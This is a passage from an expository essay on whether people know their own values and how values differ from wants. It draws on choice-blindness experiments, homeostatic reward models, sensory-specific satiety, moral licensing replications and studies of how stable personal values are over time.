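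Some invented numbers show how the last step works. Suppose that the bad feeling has two possible causes. Either the man truly disvalues eating insects, or he has a reflex disgust at them. Each has a probability of 0.5, neither makes the other more likely, and he gets the feeling if at least one is present. There are then four equally likely combinations, and he gets the feeling in three of them. He truly disvalues eating insects in two of those three, so once he has the feeling:

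> P(disvalue | feeling) = 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3

Then he learns that he has the reflex. Only two combinations remain, one in which he also disvalues eating insects and one in which he doesn't. He would feel disgusted in both, so the disgust no longer helps him tell which is true:

> P(disvalue | feeling, reflex) = 0.25 / 0.5 = 1/2

Having learned that he has the reflex, he is no surer than he was at the start that he disvalues eating insects, though he may still feel queasy. Statisticians call this pattern "explaining away". If he had instead learned that he didn't have the reflex, he could have been certain that he disvalued eating insects, because nothing else would explain the feeling.

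These numbers cancel the reduction completely because the reflex always produces the feeling. Suppose instead that the reflex, acting alone, produces it only half the time. The feeling then raises the probability that he disvalues eating insects to 0.8, and learning about the reflex lowers it to 2/3. This smaller correction is closer to the partial one Wentworth and Lorell describe.

On this account, a person can be wrong about a value in several ways. She may never have encountered the thing that would trigger the revealing reaction. She may also wrongly explain a reaction away, for example by attributing her guilt about eating meat to her upbringing when she does care about animals. To explain a feeling away, she needs some idea of what else could have caused it, and people often have none. Carruthers notes that the weather, the setting and a person's mood all affect how she feels about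 an option, and that it isn't obvious how she could separate their effects from her response to the option itself. The thirsty people who drank more after hidden happy faces could not have corrected for the faces' effect.

### Discovered or changed?

One reader objected that these examples don't involve learning about values. Someone who tries escamoles learns what they taste like. An adult may be embarrassed by what he thought at fifteen was the highest purpose of life, but the reader argued that his values have changed, as wine changes when it matures in a barrel, and that we needn't suppose he discovered a deeper value that was there all along.

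Another reader doubted that desires converge on anything. Saying that people learn about their values suggests that there is a fact to learn and that their beliefs get closer to it over time. But desires might just shift as people think and have new experiences.

The authors replied with a more limited claim, that the brain models the world as though "my values" existed and tries to learn about them. Whether anything fits that model is a separate question. They imagined a program designed to treat its input as the Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns move across a grid, when the input really comes from a webcam. The program would keep learning about the positions of patterns that didn't exist.

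They also compared values to a computer-generated apple on a television screen. There is no real apple, but a viewer can still learn about this one and predict that a spot on its skin will be there in a minute. If half the screen turns blue, she will think the television is faulty, but if the apple slowly turns into a different apple, she will think the apple has changed. In the same way, a brief oddity in someone's feelings is probably interference, while a lasting shift in what he finds rewarding is a change in his values. On this account, the fifteen-year-old's values did change if what he found rewarding changed too.

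This reply doesn't settle how to interpret feelings that break the pattern. Someone who loves singing may find it meaningless while he is ill. He could say that the illness is interfering with his feelings, or that he values singing while healthy. A real apple would settle whether the blue half of the screen was a fault, but on this account values have no equivalent of the real apple. A person can still be ignorant of a value, because she can be wrong about the pattern in her own reactions. However, that value is less substantial than the love that Cassam thinks Marcel discovered. Nothing in the mechanism ensures that her guesses will improve, either. The pattern would have to hold steady for long enough to learn, which depends on how constant values are, and her explanations for stray feelings would have to be roughly right.

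### Values in the way a person divides things up

These accounts all place values where a feeling might reveal them. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that some values lie elsewhere. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household, kept its laws sincerely, and later became an atheist. Masha's opinions, feelings and choices are now secular. But when she plans her week, she separates Shabbat from the other days and counts each day from sunset. When she plans lunch, she asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. Aronowitz thinks Masha still values parts of her old life.

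Her argument uses the framework of reinforcement learning. Before an agent can assign a number to an action in a situation, someone has to decide what counts as one action or one situation. This division is called a "state space". If Masha sorted lunches into spicy and mild, she might end up eating something different.

A designer building a program to get through hedge mazes would fix the rewards first, such as points for escaping, and then choose the most useful way to divide up the maze. One recent method scores each possible division by the utility of the best plan the program could make with it, minus the cost of computing with it:

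> value of a representation = utility of the best plan it allows − cost of using it

The program's state space would then follow from its rewards and circumstances. It would reflect the program's values without being an additional part of them.

Aronowitz argues that people are different, because their divisions have other sources. In one experiment, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, a point where French also tends to use a new verb. Old divisions can persist because they are stored in long-term memory, and rebuilding them whenever a person's values change would take effort and be risky. So someone who knew everything about Masha's current rewards still could not predict how she plans lunch. Aronowitz concludes that state spaces are part of what valuing is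 for human beings.

The evidence supports the first half of this argument better than the second. French speakers don't value changes of direction, so a division can come from something other than a person's rewards and still not be a value. Aronowitz also says she knows of no study testing whether past values survive in how people divide up their options. Someone could reply that Masha just has an old habit.

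Aronowitz's answer is that if the mismatch is only a habit, it would be sensible for Masha to drop it. If it is part of what she values, she is ambivalent and could resolve the ambivalence in either direction. In a reverse case, Zaid doesn't care about birds, but he spends a lot of time with a brother who does, and he gradually picks up his brother's way of planning around them. Aronowitz thinks this gives Zaid some reason to start caring about birds, though she isn't sure this verdict is intuitive.

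Even if such divisions are only traces of values, people easily miss them when they look inward. Masha asks herself "Meat or dairy?" without guilt or longing, so she has no feeling to interpret, and the question seems to be about what is in the fridge. Mira might sort holiday destinations by whether she could get home in a day, and think of this as a fact about flights.

### Stories and questionnaires

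Psychologists have long suspected that people can't report their deeper motives, and have tried to measure them with picture-story exercises instead. People look at pictures of social situations and write an imaginative story about each. Coders then count signs of particular motives in the stories, such as the need for affiliation, which is a capacity for getting pleasure from close, friendly relationships. Researchers call motives measured this way "implicit", and compare them with the motives that people ascribe to themselves on questionnaires.

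In 1989 David McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger argued that stories and questionnaires measure independent systems. One is driven by feeling, and the other is part of a person's picture of herself and includes her values, beliefs and goals. If so, scores from the two methods should hardly correlate. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014) tested this in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* by combining 56 samples totalling 6,151 people.

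| Motive | Correlation between stories and self-report | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All motives together | 0.130 | 0.077 to 0.183 |
| Achievement | 0.139 | 0.080 to 0.198 |
| Affiliation | 0.116 | 0.050 to 0.182 |
| Power | 0.038 | −0.055 to 0.131 |

A correlation of 0.13 means that one score accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in the other. Köllner and Schultheiss regard a correlation of around 0.10 as independence in practice, since the average correlation across many studies is unlikely ever to be exactly zero. The goals people commit to seem to follow their questionnaire answers. *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments* found that people's goals for affiliation and achievement matched the motives they ascribed to themselves in three American and German samples. Neither the goals nor the self-descriptions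 had a significant positive correlation with the stories.

So a woman could describe herself as ambitious and set ambitious goals while her stories are mostly about friendship. She may not know what she values, but a low correlation between stories and questionnaires would also appear if the story test measured motives badly. However, Köllner and Schultheiss point out that stories and questionnaires predict different outcomes, which suggests that each measures something. People may also know about a motive and not admit it. Köllner and Schultheiss expected the correlation to be lowest for power because wanting power sounds bad.

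A larger problem with using these results to show that values are hidden is that McClelland and his colleagues put values in the system that people can report. The stories are supposed to measure a lasting appetite for a certain kind of pleasure, which a person might have without thinking its object worthwhile. On Scheffler's or Kubala's account, this appetite isn't enough for her to value the object, because she must also experience her emotions about it as merited. The studies are decent evidence that people have lasting dispositions they can't report, but whether any of these are values depends on the definition.

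### Defending the opposite answer

Choice blindness experiments test whether people recognise an opinion they have just given. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a Swedish park and asked them to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with 12 moral statements. Half saw general principles and half saw current controversies, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. The experimenters then asked participants to turn back to the first page, read some of their answers aloud and explain them. By then, a strip of paper carrying the original statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing a new set underneath. Two of the new statements said the opposite of the originals, but the ratings were unchanged.

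People missed slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69 percent missed at least one of the two. Independent raters, who didn't know the original answers, judged that 53 percent of the participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. The missed reversals shifted people's answers by an average of 4.4 points, so they weren't confined to lukewarm opinions. People with stronger opinions on a statement noticed its reversal more often, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals where they had answered 1 or 9. Those who said they held strong moral views in general were no more likely to notice the reversals than the rest.

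*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar experiment, run before the 2010 Swedish election, on 12 issues that divided the two main coalitions. The experimenters changed an average of 6.8 answers on each of 113 people's forms, so that the total favoured the other side. People corrected only 22 percent of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92 percent of people accepted a total that contradicted their original position. Their voting intentions then moved towards the false total by an average of 15.9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, compared with 1.7 in a group of 47 whose answers were not changed.

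The headline figure of 48 percent who were willing to consider changing sides includes 12 percent who were undecided both before and after. One in ten switched firmly from one coalition to the other. Around half of those who weren't swayed said they had ignored the total because of their ideological identity or how they had voted before. That sounds like a value, or at least a loyalty, that people did know about and could use to overrule the form.

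The shift in voting intentions may not be general. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, used the same technique in Argentina and found no such change. They also found that people were less confident in the altered answers than in their real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, which suggests that they kept some trace of their original opinion.

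Choice blindness also affects more ordinary choices. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared pairs of answers written by AI models, and the experimenters sometimes swapped the answer a participant had chosen for the one they had rejected. The participants noticed only 9 percent of the swaps. Nobody has a deep commitment to one of two unfamiliar paragraphs, so inattention and trust that the form was accurate must explain much of this. People caught nearly half of the reversed moral statements, which suggests that they know their moral opinions better than their preferences between such answers, though the procedures differed.

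The people in the park argued for whatever was written on the paper, so their arguments are not evidence that the trick exposed hidden values. A better explanation, which *Depolarizing American voters* offers for similar results in the United States, is that people treat their own survey answers as behaviour and infer the reasons behind them. Cassam also describes self-knowledge as inference, though in this case the evidence was false. A person who can't say what she values on some question may also have no settled value on it yet, a possibility that neither Cassam nor Lawlor dwells on. Hall and his colleagues were reluctant to draw that conclusion, since it would mean that half of Swedes had no real opinion on the most prominent moral issues of the day.

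### What people get right

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from five studies with 1,144 people, reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). In three of the studies, participants made 100 choices, each between two homes to rent or two films to watch. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards participants reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers fitted mathematical models to each person's choices to estimate how much weight she had given each attribute, and compared these estimates with her report.

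Participants' reported weights closely matched their estimated weights, with an average correlation per person of 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Many participants had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the figures only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. The scientists' average guess was 0.44, and only three predicted a figure as high as 0.80.

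People could have achieved this by watching their own choices, without any inside knowledge. To test that possibility, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer to work out the weights. For homes, the choosers' reports explained about twice as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' did, and for films about five times as much. The choosers seem to have had some information that their choices didn't reveal. It may have been direct awareness of how they were deciding. It may also have been memories of earlier choices or theories about themselves, although people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

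These results count against any sweeping claim that people lack self-knowledge. But the conditions favoured accurate reports, because the tables named every attribute that could matter, the instructions told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, and the questions came straight afterwards. In Farber (2026), a student thesis on food choice, by contrast, only 12.9 percent of 471 people ranked first the attribute that had most influenced their choices, barely better than picking one of the nine at random. But Farber's participants made just 27 choices each, and Morris and colleagues found in simulations that they needed many choices to measure one person's weights accurately. Farber may have been comparing people's reports with a poor estimate of what had influenced them.

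A person can also report correctly how much each factor counted in her choice without knowing which value made those factors matter. Suppose Mira chooses a flat and says that location mattered most. A model fitted to her choices might show that she is entirely right. She may still not have noticed that every flat she liked was near the station with trains to her sister's town, and so may not know that location mattered because she values being close to her sister.

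## What satisfaction does to a want and to a value

Mira's lunch on Tuesday ended her want for lunch, but after her Sunday call she cared about her sister as much as before. Appetite researchers can explain fairly precisely why a meal ends hunger and why hunger returns. It is less clear what it would mean to satisfy a value. Philosophers have argued that people don't stop valuing something because they get it, and psychologists have tested whether people who have just done something good are less inclined to do good again.

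### Why a meal ends hunger

The body keeps certain quantities, such as its temperature and blood sugar, close to a preferred level called a set point. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built a theory of reward on this. They define drive as a function of the gap between the body's present state and its set point. The reward from eating or drinking something is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

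> reward = drive before − drive after

In a simple version, drive is the square of the gap between the set point and the current level. Suppose Mira's set point for energy is 10, her level at noon is 4, and each meal raises it by 3.

| Meal | Level before | Level after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 7 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| Second | 7 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
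| Third | 10 | 13 | 0 | 9 | −9 |

The same food is worth 27 at the first meal, 9 at the second and −9 at the third. The first meal closes half of the gap but removes three quarters of the drive, because squaring makes large gaps count for more. The third meal takes Mira past her set point. In this model, being too full is a deviation just as being hungry is, so the third meal is a punishment.

The want comes back because the body uses up what it has taken in. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield include this in their version of the model by letting the internal state drift when nothing comes in, as thirst grows in someone who doesn't drink. Suppose Mira stops after two meals and her level then falls by half a unit an hour. Two hours later it is 9. The sandwich her colleague offers would raise it to 12 and be worth −3, so she turns it down. After twelve hours without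 food, her level is back at 4 and a meal is worth 27 again.

Could Mira come out ahead by going hungry on purpose, so as to enjoy her food more? Keramati and Gutkin prove that she couldn't, as long as she prefers rewards sooner rather than later. Suppose a reward that comes one step later counts for only a fraction γ of the same reward now. Then for any course of action that ends at the set point:

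> total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

The starting drive is fixed, so she can increase her reward only by keeping her drive low along the way. If she begins at 10 and fasts until she reaches 7, the fast reduces her reward by 9. The meal that restores her adds 9, but because it comes later, it counts for only 8.1 with γ at 0.9. An animal cannot accumulate this kind of reward without limit, since all of it comes from getting rid of a lack.

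Animals also eat and drink before their bodies run short, which seems hard to explain with a theory based on gaps. Keramati and Gutkin answer that an animal can learn that a gap is coming and act to prevent it.

In an older experiment on thirst, what made animals work for water was different from what made them stop. The animals first learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then made the green key useless and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and straight into the stomach in the other. The animals that could taste the water took up the yellow key and slowed down once they had drunk enough. The others never took to it. Yet water in the stomach did quench thirst. When animals received part of their water by each route, they stopped at the same total however the experimenter divided it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that an animal uses taste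 to estimate how much a drink will lower its drive, while the water that reaches the body determines when the thirst ends. This would also explain why animals like saccharin, which tastes nourishing but has no nutritional value.

Very tasty food can keep people eating after they have had enough. Keramati and Gutkin model this by adding a fixed bonus for tastiness, which delays the end of the want but doesn't prevent it. If each of Mira's meals carried a bonus of 12, the third would be worth 3 instead of −9, so she would eat it. A fourth would be worth −15, so she would stop there. She would behave as though her set point were 12 instead of 10.

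Keramati and Gutkin's theory covers only rewards for which the body has a regulatory system. They leave open how it might extend to company or novelty, and a value such as honesty is even less like a regulated bodily state such as blood sugar.

### A change of dish

At two o'clock Mira might refuse a sandwich and accept a slice of cake. This is partly because of sensory-specific satiety, in which a food becomes less pleasant as someone eats it, compared with foods they haven't been eating. Her energy needs alone don't explain the choice, since either food would take her past her set point.

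*The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* describes how Edmund Rolls discovered that satiety can be specific to one food. He was recording from a neuron in a monkey's hypothalamus that responded to the sight of food and to a sweet taste. The neuron stopped responding after the monkey had eaten its fill of the sweet food. Rolls then offered the monkey a peanut from his pocket, and the neuron fired strongly, although he had expected such neurons to stop responding to all food once the monkey was full.

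*Sensory specific satiety* (Wilkinson and Brunstrom, 2016) reports an experiment in which women who had gone three hours without food tasted and rated four snacks, ate as much as they liked of one, and rated all four again. Their desire for the snack they had eaten fell by about 32 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, compared with about 7 for the other three. It made no significant difference whether the women knew they could or couldn't switch to another snack afterwards. The paper also describes earlier work in which people with amnesia showed the same effect over several meals, so it doesn't depend on remembering what one has just eaten.

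A want can therefore fade while the need behind it remains, and a new want can appear after the need has gone. In one study that Wilkinson and Brunstrom cite, people ate 60 percent more when a meal had four courses instead of one. That figure is probably too high. Embling, Pink and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of food variety on intake of a meal*, combined 30 studies and found that variety increased intake by about 0.4 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. They judged the risk of bias to be high across the studies.

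### Wanting what one has never enjoyed

A hungry animal might want food because it remembers how good food was the last time it was hungry. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether wanting depends on such memories by using a taste that their rats had only ever found disgusting. A metal lever came out of the wall with a particular sound, and then a solution about three times as salty as seawater ran into the rat's mouth through a tube. The rats soon learned to turn away from this lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled a second lever, which was followed by sugar, and ignored a third, which was followed by nothing.

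After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, the researchers gave the rats injections that mimic severe salt deficiency, a state none of them had ever been in. The next day the salt lever appeared without any salt. The rats went to it the first time they saw it, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They had not yet tasted salt in this state, so they could not have learned that it would now be pleasant. Their behaviour towards the other levers stayed the same. When the researchers gave them the salty solution later that day, the rats reacted much as they did to sugar. Some days later, after the rats had eaten enough salt to restore their balance, the lever attracted them much less.

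Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates the pull of a cue at each encounter, by combining what the animal has learned about the cue with the current state of its body. They allow that practice with the sugar lever may have helped the rats to treat a lever as attractive, though that wouldn't explain why only the salt lever changed. They measured "wanting" in the sense of a pull towards a cue, and a drugged rat's situation is very different from that of a woman choosing lunch. Still, the experiment makes it hard to see such a want as a stored attitude towards salt, because the rats knew the same things about the lever on both days but wanted it only when they lacked salt.

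Tiredness can make Mira wish she didn't have to ring her sister, so her body also affects what she feels like doing on a Sunday. But if she were just as tired and someone told her that her sister had collapsed, she would still be frightened at once.

### A watch already on the wrist

Philosophers have discussed satisfaction largely in debates about immortality. Bernard Williams argued that anyone who lived long enough would end up like Elena Makropulos, an opera character who has been 42 for 300 years and is bored with everything. Some of a person's desires, such as the desire for a good meal, are conditional, meaning that she has them only on the assumption that she will be alive. Others, which Williams called categorical, give her a reason to go on living, such as a desire to finish her book or to fight for justice. In an endless life, he thought, her categorical desires would either stop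 motivating her or change so much that she would no longer be the same person.

Mitchell-Yellin (2021), in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, replies that Williams should have been thinking about values. A desire, he says, resembles a command. It makes no sense to order someone to shut a door she has already shut, or to go on wanting the watch that is on one's wrist. The owner may want to keep the watch, show it off or take care of it, but those are different desires. When someone gives a watch away and says "I don't want this watch anymore", he means he doesn't want to keep it.

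Valuing a watch differs from wanting one because getting the watch begins or continues the valuing. Mitchell-Yellin describes valuing, much as Scheffler does, as a cluster of dispositions. A woman who values a watch in a shop window thinks it is a good one, is glad to see it there, thinks she has reason to care about it, and wants to have it and look after it. After she buys it, all of this still makes sense. She is glad to see it on the dresser and upset when it gets scratched.

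Mitchell-Yellin's argument is about which attitudes make sense, and he accepts that people sometimes go on wanting what they have. He argues that we can fairly say to them, "But you already have that watch", whereas it would be silly to say this to a woman who values her watch. The way the body ends a want supports him only loosely, because hunger fades when the body changes, and it would fade even in an animal to which the idea of making sense doesn't apply.

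Valuing something also brings desires, above all to protect it and help it do well. Someone who wants a watch gets what she wants when she buys one. Someone who wants her watch to be safe could get her wish without doing anything, but someone who wants *to protect* her watch has to act herself, and she never finishes, because a watch that is safe today could be lost tomorrow. Her other attitudes also help sustain this desire. Mira's wish to look after her sister might lapse for a week, but as long as she loves her sister and thinks her worth looking after, those attitudes can revive it.

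Mitchell-Yellin tests this by supposing that he puts his watch in a safe-deposit box and a trustworthy oracle tells him it will be safe for ever. He then has nothing left to do for the watch, not even check on it, so it no longer gives him a reason to stay alive. He thinks such cases are unusual. Even in this one, he can still think the watch is a fine thing and be pleased that it exists, so most of the valuing continues.

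### Wants that are never finished

Other philosophers had already answered Williams by pointing to desires that satisfaction doesn't end. The desire for self-improvement is never fully satisfied, and people can satisfy the desire for sexual pleasure again and again. If wants like these can last for ever, lasting through satisfaction doesn't distinguish values from wants.

Mitchell-Yellin replies that these desires last because of their objects, and that they would still have no point once satisfied. That seems right, but the same is true of the desires he finds in valuing. The desire to protect a sister lasts because protecting her is never finished, and he compares such desires to the desire to perfect oneself. He also grants that a person can want to protect something without valuing it. An open-ended desire is therefore not a sign of an underlying value.

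The comparison between Mira's lunch and her sister was also slightly unfair, because wanting lunch on Tuesday is a single episode and caring about her sister is a lasting disposition. We should compare her care with her disposition to get hungry, which lunch doesn't use up either. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, eating closes the gap but doesn't move the set point. We should compare Tuesday's want for lunch with Sunday's wish to ring her sister, which ends when she has rung and comes back a week later. Satisfaction ends a particular want but leaves in place the appetite or value that produced it.

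Wants and values still differ in what happens between one occasion and the next. When Mira is full, she can be indifferent to food until she gets hungry again, and nobody would conclude that anything was wrong with her appetite. If she were as indifferent to her sister from Sunday night until the following Sunday, we would doubt that she cared about her at all.

How sharply satisfaction separates wants from values also depends on what a desire is. On Scanlon's account, a desired thing keeps coming to mind in a favourable light, and a watch can do that long after its owner has bought it. Mitchell-Yellin agrees that a desire in this sense could reasonably outlast possession. He says that Williams can't appeal to this account, because Williams thinks that desires give people their reasons, whereas Scanlon thinks that desires reflect reasons people already take themselves to have. This is a fair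 reply to Williams, but someone asking only whether satisfaction separates wants from values can adopt Scanlon's account, which makes the separation much less sharp. The separation is sharpest on the action theory, since nobody is disposed to go and get what she believes she already has.

### How values end

Values might wear out. The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun points out that people can rarely keep responding forever to what is good about a thing, even when it is as good as ever. For example, a man may stop minding the scratches on his watch because he has had it for so long.

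Mitchell-Yellin offers counterexamples, such as the lifelong Red Sox fan who still agonises over a defeat in October, and the woman in her eighties, married since she was eighteen, who holds her husband's hand as he dies. They show that a value can last a lifetime, though not that most do. His better point is that a value can be present without showing itself. A father trying to get his children to bed may feel nothing about a new scratch on his watch. If he notices that the watch is about to go out with the recycling, he will dig through the bin for it. He valued the watch all along, but getting the children to bed masked this.

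On Mitchell-Yellin's view, a value ends when its object is lost. Once the recycling plant has melted the watch down, the father can say only that he *valued* it, because he can no longer protect it or keep track of its condition. A want doesn't need an existing object, since an inventor can sensibly want something that doesn't exist and then make it. An immortal person would therefore have more reason to fear outliving what she cared about than getting what she wanted.

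Mitchell-Yellin also applies this to people. He thinks it makes no sense to value a relationship with someone who has died, although one can cherish the memories. This is less convincing than the case of the watch. Even if death ends the relationship, Mira cares about her sister and not only about their relationship. If her sister died, Mira could still keep a promise to her or defend her reputation, and would see herself as doing so for her sister's sake. Values such as honesty don't fit the pattern well either, since it is hard to say what losing their object would be.

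### Does a good deed use up a value?

Juechems and Summerfield propose that people acquire set points for many things besides food and warmth, including moral worth. If they are right, the desire to be kind could work rather like hunger. A person who felt she had fallen short would want to do some good, a good deed would close the gap, and for a while another good deed would be worth less to her. The two researchers don't claim that all behaviour works this way, since people also eat extra dessert when they are full. They acknowledge that money looks like an exception, because getting rich doesn't always blunt the desire to get richer. In reply, they cite evidence that taxi drivers tend to go home once they have earned a certain amount, even on busy days.

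Psychologists have looked for such a pattern in moral conduct. They use the term moral licensing for cases where someone who has behaved well then behaves less well than she otherwise would have. In a 2001 study, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller asked people whether they agreed with a set of sexist remarks. Some saw blatant remarks, such as that most women are better off at home with the children, and others saw milder ones about "some women". Everyone then imagined hiring a salesperson for a cement company and said whether the job would suit a man or a woman better. Men who had had the chance to reject the blatant remarks leaned more towards a man than those who had seen the milder ones. The difference was 0.87 standard deviations, which is a large effect, but among women it was only 0.10. In 2009 Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin found that people who had written about their own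 good traits gave less to charity and cooperated less.

Such findings have two main explanations, which have different implications for values. One compares good deeds to deposits in a bank. A person builds up moral credit and then spends it on something she knows is wrong. This is close to the idea of a moral set point. The other explanation, which Monin and Miller favoured, is that a good deed works as a credential that changes how a later act looks. A man who thinks the cement job would suit a man may keep quiet for fear of seeming sexist, but once he has rejected some sexist remarks, he feels safe saying what he thinks. He may value equal treatment as much as before and only worry less about appearances.

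Later attempts to repeat these studies have mostly found little or no effect. In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014), Irene Blanken and colleagues repeated the work on good traits with samples of 105, 150 and 940 people, and found no licensing in any of them. A group of laboratories that jointly repeated the cement study found an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, similar for men and women.

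Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated Monin and Miller's other experiment with 932 people in the United States. Participants first chose one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. One applicant was clearly the best, and the researchers varied whether this was a white woman, a black man or a white man. Participants then said whether a second job would better suit a man or a woman or, in another version, a white or a black person. In the original experiment, people who had seen an outstanding woman or black man then expressed stronger preferences for men or for white people. In the replication, the effect for ethnicity was between 0.02 and 0.08, depending on which participants the researchers counted. The effect for gender was between −0.50 and −0.38, so people who had seen the outstanding woman were less inclined to prefer a man afterwards.

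Estimates from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have also fallen. The first meta-analysis, in 2015, found an average effect of 0.31. Kuper and Bott, in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, reanalysed the evidence to correct for journals' preference for positive results. One correction method gave 0.18 and another gave −0.05.

### The effect of an audience

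The newest meta-analysis, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025), covers 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. The average effect was 0.21 overall, 0.26 in published results and 0.02 in unpublished ones. After correction for publication bias, the overall estimate fell slightly below zero. Rotella and colleagues then sorted the results by whether anyone could see what the participants were doing.

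| Could others see what participants did? | Number of effects | Participants | Average effect | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | about 0 |
| Partly, or unclear | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | about 0 |
| Yes | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

Whether anyone saw a good deed should matter if the deed relieved pressure to prove oneself to others, but not if it temporarily satisfied a value, since the person knows what she did either way. Rotella and colleagues therefore think licensing is about reputation, and they describe the evidence that it also works through self-image as inconclusive.

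The evidence for an effect in front of an audience is thin. The 11 results come from about 50 people each on average, and the corrected estimate could plausibly lie anywhere between 0 and 0.79. The experiments with an audience may also have differed from the others in other respects. Xiao and colleagues also looked for a link with reputation by asking people how much they generally worried about what others thought of them. This worry was no less closely related to people's answers among those who had a credential than among those who did not, though one might expect a weaker relationship if credentials calm the worry. But the study was online, with nobody watching, and the researchers had not planned a sample large enough to settle this question.

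Most of these experiments also measured conduct or stated preferences, such as how much people gave or whom they would hire. They didn't test whether people who had just been generous thought generosity less worthwhile, or were less upset to see someone go hungry. Scheffler and Mitchell-Yellin both hold that valuing something consists largely in such judgments and feelings. So even a large licensing effect wouldn't show that anyone's values had weakened, since people might only have felt less pressure to act on them.

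One large replication came closer to measuring what people care about. In the online experiment reported in *No Evidence of Within-Domain Moral Licensing in the Environmental Domain*, some of the 1,765 participants recalled things they had done for the environment. Doing so didn't reduce their support for a green energy policy or their intentions to act in environmentally friendly ways, whatever their attitude to the environment. There was therefore no sign that those who cared most felt they had done their share.

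Moral worth, in Juechems and Summerfield's sense, is a fact about the person herself, like her blood sugar. If Mira wants to be a good sister, she may feel on Sunday evening that she has done enough for now, but if she wants her sister to get well, the call hasn't achieved that.

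## How constant values are over the years, and wants over a day

Mira believes that how much she cares about her sister hasn't changed in ten years. To find out whether values last, psychologists ask the same people about their values at different times. Most now rely on a theory that Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. Schwartz treats a value as a broad goal that a person thinks desirable and that guides her in many situations. He proposed that people everywhere recognise the same ten kinds of value but rank them differently.

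| Group | Values | Shared aim |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | benevolence, universalism | caring for other people, whether close or distant |
| Conservation | security, conformity, tradition | keeping life safe and predictable |
| Self-enhancement | achievement, power | gaining a strong position in society |
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation | exploring, creating and taking risks |

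The tenth value, hedonism, falls between self-enhancement and openness to change. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with self-transcendence opposite self-enhancement and conservation opposite openness to change. Neighbouring values are easy to pursue together, while opposite ones conflict, as when someone turns down a promotion to look after a relative.

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) describes two questionnaires based on the theory. In the older one, people rate 57 value terms from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Many people find this hard, so Schwartz and his colleagues also developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which people read short descriptions of imaginary characters, such as a woman who thinks it important to be very successful, and rate on a six-point scale how much each character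 is like them.

Most people rate nearly every value as important, so researchers usually subtract a person's average rating from each of her ratings. If Mira's average is 4 and she gives benevolence 6 and power 1, her scores are +2 and −3. These scores show how much each value matters to her compared with her other values, so one can't rise unless another falls. According to *The structure of intraindividual value change*, which drew on four studies that followed people over time, when one value becomes more important to someone, compatible values rise slightly and opposed values fall.

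### Rank, average and order

Suppose Mira, Omar and Lin score 3, 4 and 5 for benevolence, and ten years later score 4, 5 and 6. Their order hasn't changed, so rank-order stability is perfect, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, even though the group's average has risen by a point. If they had scored 5, 4 and 3 the second time, the average would have stayed the same but the correlation would have been −1.

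Neither figure shows whether Mira still ranks benevolence above security and security above power. Researchers check that by measuring profile stability, the correlation between one person's scores for all her values at one time and her scores for the same values at another.

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, examined all three kinds of constancy in a Dutch panel whose members answered the same questions seven times between 2008 and 2020. Most other studies are shorter. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, followed young adults for eight years. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, questioned Australians twice. *Stability and change of basic personal values in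 mid to late adolescence* covers teenagers.

| Study | People | Time between measurements | Rank-order correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid to late adolescence* | Adolescents | 3 years | 0.30 to 0.56, depending on the value |
| Vecchione and colleagues | 270 people aged 20 to 28 | 4 years, then another 4 | 0.69, then 0.77 on average |
| Lake and colleagues | 2,875 Australian adults | 2 years | 0.55 on average |
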